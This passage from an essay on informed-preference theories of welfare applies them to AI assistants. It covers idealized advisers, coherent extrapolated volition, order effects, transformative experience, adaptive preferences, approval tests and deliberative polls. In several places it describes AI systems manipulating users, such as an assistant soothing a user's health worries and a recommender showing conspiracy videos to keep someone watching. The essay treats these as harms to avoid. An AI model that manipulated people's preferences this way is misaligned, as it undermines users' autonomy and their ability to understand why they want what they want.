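Loeb (1995) explains why such theories are attractive. People identify with their motives in a way that they don't with their beliefs. Perfectly informed people would all believe the same things but could still want different ones, so it seems possible to correct someone's beliefs and leave her recognisably herself. Loeb nevertheless finds the theories untenable. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a review of this debate posted on the forum LessWrong, Loeb objects that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that Brandt's limit would make a person's good depend on the science of her day.

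Informed preferences can also change. Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster, and he thought such cases were a problem for any theory that equates a person's good with satisfied desires. He chose a happiness theory of welfare instead, according to a summary from the Social Science Library. Harsanyi avoids the problem by counting only the informed preferences a person currently has. This gives a definite answer at any moment, but it settles by definition how to weigh earlier and later selves.

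David Enoch raised another challenge in 2005, asking why anyone who thinks that desires create value should correct them. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right. Correcting desires therefore seems to assume that value is independent of them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies that the information is meant to show a person what an option would really be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, even though they would love it. This reply justifies correcting Ron's belief about his medicine, but is less helpful if the information would also change what Ron cares about.

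### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related idea, "coherent extrapolated volition", as the goal for an AI system far more capable than people. The system would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would satisfy the wish behind his request.

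Longer extrapolations are riskier, and Yudkowsky names three ways they can go wrong. The extrapolated wish may be hard to explain to people as they are now ("distance"), the system may be unable to predict which wish they would reach ("spread"), or their wishes may contradict one another ("muddle"). He wants the system to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to require much more certainty to impose a plan than to prevent something people would regret.

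Yudkowsky's proposal counts future changes of mind before they happen, so a system with an accurate extrapolation wouldn't need to wait for preferences to drift. But no developer could check the extrapolation against feedback from the people it describes, because they don't exist. Gwern suggests that the proposal is so similar to full-information accounts that objections to one apply to the other. A commenter on the post disagrees, because in those accounts an informed self judges how good a life is, whereas in Yudkowsky's system it would judge which ethical theory to follow.

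### Can one self compare every life?

Some choices determine what kind of person will later judge them. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives the examples of choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. She doubts that a fully informed adviser could settle such choices.

Part of her argument concerns the adviser's authority. Norlin (1995), in a review, recounts the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathise with the friends to understand the discomfort she causes, and might then urge her to be gentler. If the woman herself lacks that empathy, the advice may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving self wants her to.

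Rosati also argues that the adviser is impossible. A person can taste both liquorice and peach ice cream without changing much, but the sort of person who can fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others cannot fully appreciate a life of determined insensitivity. To appreciate both lives, the adviser would have to change character so completely that it would have no standpoint of its own from which to prefer either.

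Sobel had reached a similar conclusion in 1994 by asking how the adviser could learn about the lives. If it only hears reports, it may miss what can only be learned from experience. If it lives each life in turn, each affects how it experiences the next, so a former concert pianist can't experience the life of someone who has never heard an orchestra. If it forgets each life before starting another, it has a separate verdict from each and no agreed way to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's explanation that the limitations the theory removes help shape our capacity to value things at all.

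Defenders have several replies. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) treats a person's ideals as part of her motives, so the informed self can take into account the kind of person she hopes to become. Gwern reports that Stephen Campbell would compare lives in pairs and accept a roughly accurate ranking, and that Anton Tupa denies that the adviser must adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. One could also accept that some lives are incomparable if different informed selves would recommend different ones.

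The most practical reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require complete information, and that Rosati describes more ordinary conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows what information is available. That standard is enough for most of an assistant's work. The assistant needs to determine whether a user would still want long answers if she knew how many mistakes they contained, and it can do so without ranking all her possible lives. The objections matter more for life-changing choices and for plans as ambitious as Yudkowsky's.

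### When the order of the facts matters

Even with only two facts, the order in which a person learns them can change the result. Suppose a student is choosing between full solutions and hints. Her preference runs from −1 (hints) to +1 (full solutions) and starts at 0. One fact is that students who read full solutions finish sooner, which alone would support +1. The other is that students who use hints remember more a month later, which alone would support −1. Each fact moves her halfway from her current position to the one it supports:

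new preference = (old preference + position the fact supports) / 2

| Order | Start | After one fact | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, then memory | 0 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Memory, then speed | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

She knows the same facts in both cases but ends up with opposite preferences. Repeating the facts, as Brandt's procedure requires, doesn't remove the difference. If she keeps alternating between the two, her preference settles near −0.33 when the fact about memory comes last and near +0.33 when the fact about speed does.

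A defender of full-information accounts can call this faulty reasoning, because an ideal reasoner would weigh both facts together. This is a good reply for beliefs, since someone who updates by Bayes' rule reaches the same probabilities whatever order she receives the evidence in. It is less convincing when experiences change the standards she judges by. A year in a monastery followed by a year in a busy restaurant may produce a different person from the same two years in reverse, and neither order is correct.

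Sobel mentions that a careful test of ice-cream flavours would vary the order of tasting, so that lingering toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. Developers could likewise give the two facts to random halves of a group in opposite orders. If the halves ended up at −0.25 and +0.25, their average of 0 would make informed students look indifferent, even though every student has a preference that depends on the order.

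### Finding out what one wants, or coming to want something else

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish two easily confused kinds of preference change. In the first, a person learns what she wanted all along. For example, a new user tries long and short answers, and her choices settle as she discovers which suit her. Because what she wants stays fixed, an assistant can try to satisfy it before she has discovered it herself. The same approach can account for new facts she learns and, given a model of how she reasons, for what she would conclude if she thought for longer.

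Sometimes a person's values themselves change, through drift, choice or a transforming experience, and her old and new preferences may be equally well informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore regard informed preferences as only a partial solution for AI systems that assist someone over a long period.

In principle, one could distinguish a change due to new information from a change in values by giving the earlier self the later self's information. If a user who liked long answers in spring would have switched to short ones on learning of mistakes in the long ones, the change came from information. If no fact would have changed her mind, her values probably changed. But some information comes only with experience, so the earlier self can't simply be told it.

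*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, made such cases famous. Paul imagines being able to become a vampire. Those who have done it recommend it, but their enthusiasm may come from being vampires, and a human can't know what it is like. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent, which may teach a person something she could learn in no other way and also change what she cares about most. By the time she has the information, she may no longer have her original values. Paul suggests that people choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

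Several critics think ordinary decision-making works better than this suggests. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn enough from others' testimony to decide without knowing what an experience is like. Pettigrew treats a person as uncertain about how much she will value the outcome. If 70% of people like her come to value parenthood at +10 and 30% at −8, its expected value for her is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6.

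These replies show how someone could make a sensible choice, but they don't show that parents have the informed preference, because the +10 comes from people after parenthood has changed their values. An assistant can tell a user how parenthood turned out for others, including those who regretted it, but it should not conclude from the satisfied majority that she "really" wants a child.

### Judging how a preference changed

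If information can't settle the choice between a person's old and new values, the way she came to change may help. Franklin and colleagues begin with meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. For example, someone may have racist instincts and wish she didn't. A recommender that learned only from her clicks would serve those instincts, even though she wants to be rid of them.

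Franklin and colleagues also point out that the usual conditions for an informed preference, such as calm reflection and enough time, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel most themselves in emotional moments, and there is evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A developer who always favours calm judgments is therefore favouring some people's meta-preferences over others'. Using each person's own meta-preferences is fairer, but these can also drift, and an AI system can influence them. A weak meta-preference, such as a mild wish to be different, also shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

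People also have preferences about how others may change their preferences. A woman might want to enjoy jazz more and still object to an app that slips it into her playlists without telling her. Franklin and colleagues report an argument that covert influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. On this view, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not.

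Nora Ammann's 2023 work on AI and value change also treats legitimacy as a question about process. Roughly, she considers a change legitimate if the person can still steer and correct how their values develop. An AI system can then do wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by obstructing legitimate ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is not obvious how to draw the line between the two.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) responds to a similar concern with a proposal for product design. Nudges, such as enrolling employees in a pension by default, influence people without removing any options. Koralus fears that AI systems that nudge people across much of their lives would erode their autonomy, so he wants assistants to ask questions that help users reach their own judgments, as Socrates did. The choice of questions can also steer people, but a user can at least see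 a question and dispute it.

### Preferences formed under deprivation

A preference can have a troubling history even if nobody manipulated the person who holds it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person has come to want only what is available, through a process she neither notices nor controls. He distinguishes this from character planning, in which a person deliberately learns to like what she has.

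Elster also suggests a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. If a woman moves from the country to a city, comes to prefer the city, and still prefers it after moving back, she has probably learned something. If her preference changes with her address each time, it looks adaptive. Similarly, a user whose cheap subscription offers only short answers might say she likes them. A developer could test this preference by giving her long answers for a month, returning her to short ones, and asking which she prefers at each stage.

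Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme reached them. If a government aims only to satisfy existing preferences, it has little reason to help people who have stopped hoping for more. Nussbaum therefore judges societies by a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, whether or not people ask for them.

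Critics warn that this can lead to paternalism, especially towards poor women. Uma Narayan argues that a woman who follows a restrictive custom may see its disadvantages clearly and accept them as part of a bargain, because her alternatives are worse. Serene Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but denies that having them makes someone incapable of judging her own life. She wants outsiders to intervene only after talking with people about what they would want in better conditions.

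It helps an assistant to distinguish between what a person chooses and what she thinks of her options. If a user with little money asks for the cheapest meal plan, the assistant should write it even though hardship shaped the request, but it should not record that she doesn't want better food.

### Is later approval enough?

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change in their preferences provides useful evidence only if approval is much more common after good processes than after bad ones. Asking seems to respect their judgment, but an assistant that soothes Alice out of her worries about her health also wins her approval. Suppose 90% of people approve of a change that came from good reasons and 85% approve of one that came from manipulation. If both kinds of change are equally likely to begin with, a person's approval raises the probability of good reasons from 50% to only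 about 51%.

People can later be glad of a choice that wasn't the better one, even if nobody manipulated them. Harman imagines parents deciding whether to have their baby's deafness cured. If they don't, they will later be glad they didn't, because they will love the child as he has become. Their gladness may be entirely reasonable without showing that they made the better choice.

Requiring approval beforehand has the opposite fault, because many people who have lost a prejudice would have refused to lose it. A more revealing test is whether someone still approves of the change once she knows how it came about. John Christman's account of autonomy uses a similar test, which is whether the person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. For example, a recommender's developers could tell Bob that it showed him conspiracy videos because those videos kept him watching,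 then ask whether he still approves. If 80% of people still approve of a good process after such an explanation, but only 30% approve of a manipulative one, approval raises the probability of a good process from 50% to 73%. The test fails if the system has also changed what people think of such methods.

### What a system could measure

No measurement shows directly that a preference is informed, but several can make some explanations less likely.

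| Measurement | Encouraging result | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again after time to reflect, with different wording | The answer stays the same | Habit, or manipulation with lasting effects |
| Correct a belief behind the preference | The preference changes with the belief | A one-sided selection of true facts |
| Ask for reasons, then offer new choices | The choices fit the reasons | A justification she picked up from the assistant |
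| Stop the influence for a random group | The preference remains | Successful indoctrination |

Asking people again mainly helps to tell a changed preference from passing noise, a problem that came up in the kidney study. The wording needs to vary each time because, as Koralus notes, people may answer differently when they choose an option than when they reject one.

Updating a user's beliefs can help show whether her values have changed. Suppose a user chose detailed answers 80% of the time, but only 40% after learning that they contained more mistakes. The developers then fix the mistakes and tell her. If she returns to about 80%, she probably valued accuracy all along. If she stays at 40%, her values may have changed, but she may also have formed a habit, or she may not believe the developers.

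Reasons are harder to check, because people who choose consistently don't always describe their own rule well. Formal methods can help test whether a set of reasons holds together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe argumentation frameworks, which take a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others. The frameworks then compute which sets of arguments a person could accept together. There is often more than one such set. They suggest keeping all of them to avoid dogmatism, so a system might find two defensible preferences instead of one.

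Stopping the influence shows how long a change lasts, but a lasting change is not necessarily legitimate. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, for example, the shift in people's moral judgments outlasted their conversations with a chatbot. They may have thought through good arguments or absorbed one-sided ones.

### Deliberative polls

Groups of citizens sometimes go through a version of this process in public. In a deliberative poll, a format the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material and bring them together for a few days. They discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and then answer the same survey again. Fishkin wants to find out what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the issues.

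Opinions can change a lot during a deliberative poll. At the first one, held in Britain in 1994 with about 300 participants, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. At America in One Room, a 2019 event with more than 500 voters, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%.

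The American researchers also surveyed a control group, and both groups answered again about a year later. The participants still differed from the control group in their voting intentions and behaviour, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. A lasting effect on voting doesn't show that every change of opinion lasted, so testing that requires asking the same opinion questions again. For example, if support for a policy among participants goes from 60% to 40% after the event and 50% a year later, while the control group goes from 60% to 58% and then 56%, the estimated effect is −18 points right after the event and −6 points a year later. Two thirds of the effect has disappeared, perhaps because people forgot what they learned or because the group's influence wore off.

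Supporters say that deliberation reveals informed opinion, whereas many answers to ordinary surveys come from people who have hardly thought about the question. But if someone had no opinion before a deliberative event, the event must have helped create the one they hold afterwards. Organisers influence the result when they choose the briefing material, the experts and the order of topics. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found some evidence against the worry that group pressure drives changes in opinion. In an Australian citizens' jury, attitudes changed more while jurors were absorbing information and reflecting than during the formal discussions. This was one small jury, and the result doesn't rule out influence from the choice of information.

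Repeating an event with different organisers, different materials and a different order of presentation would test how much these choices matter. If the groups still reached similar conclusions, there would be better reason to think their opinions represent what an informed public would think. A developer who trained a shared model on those opinions would still be giving them to millions of people who had not heard the arguments, though those people might have agreed if they had. The developer could instead have the chatbot present the arguments on request, and change its default only if opinion among the wider public also changed.
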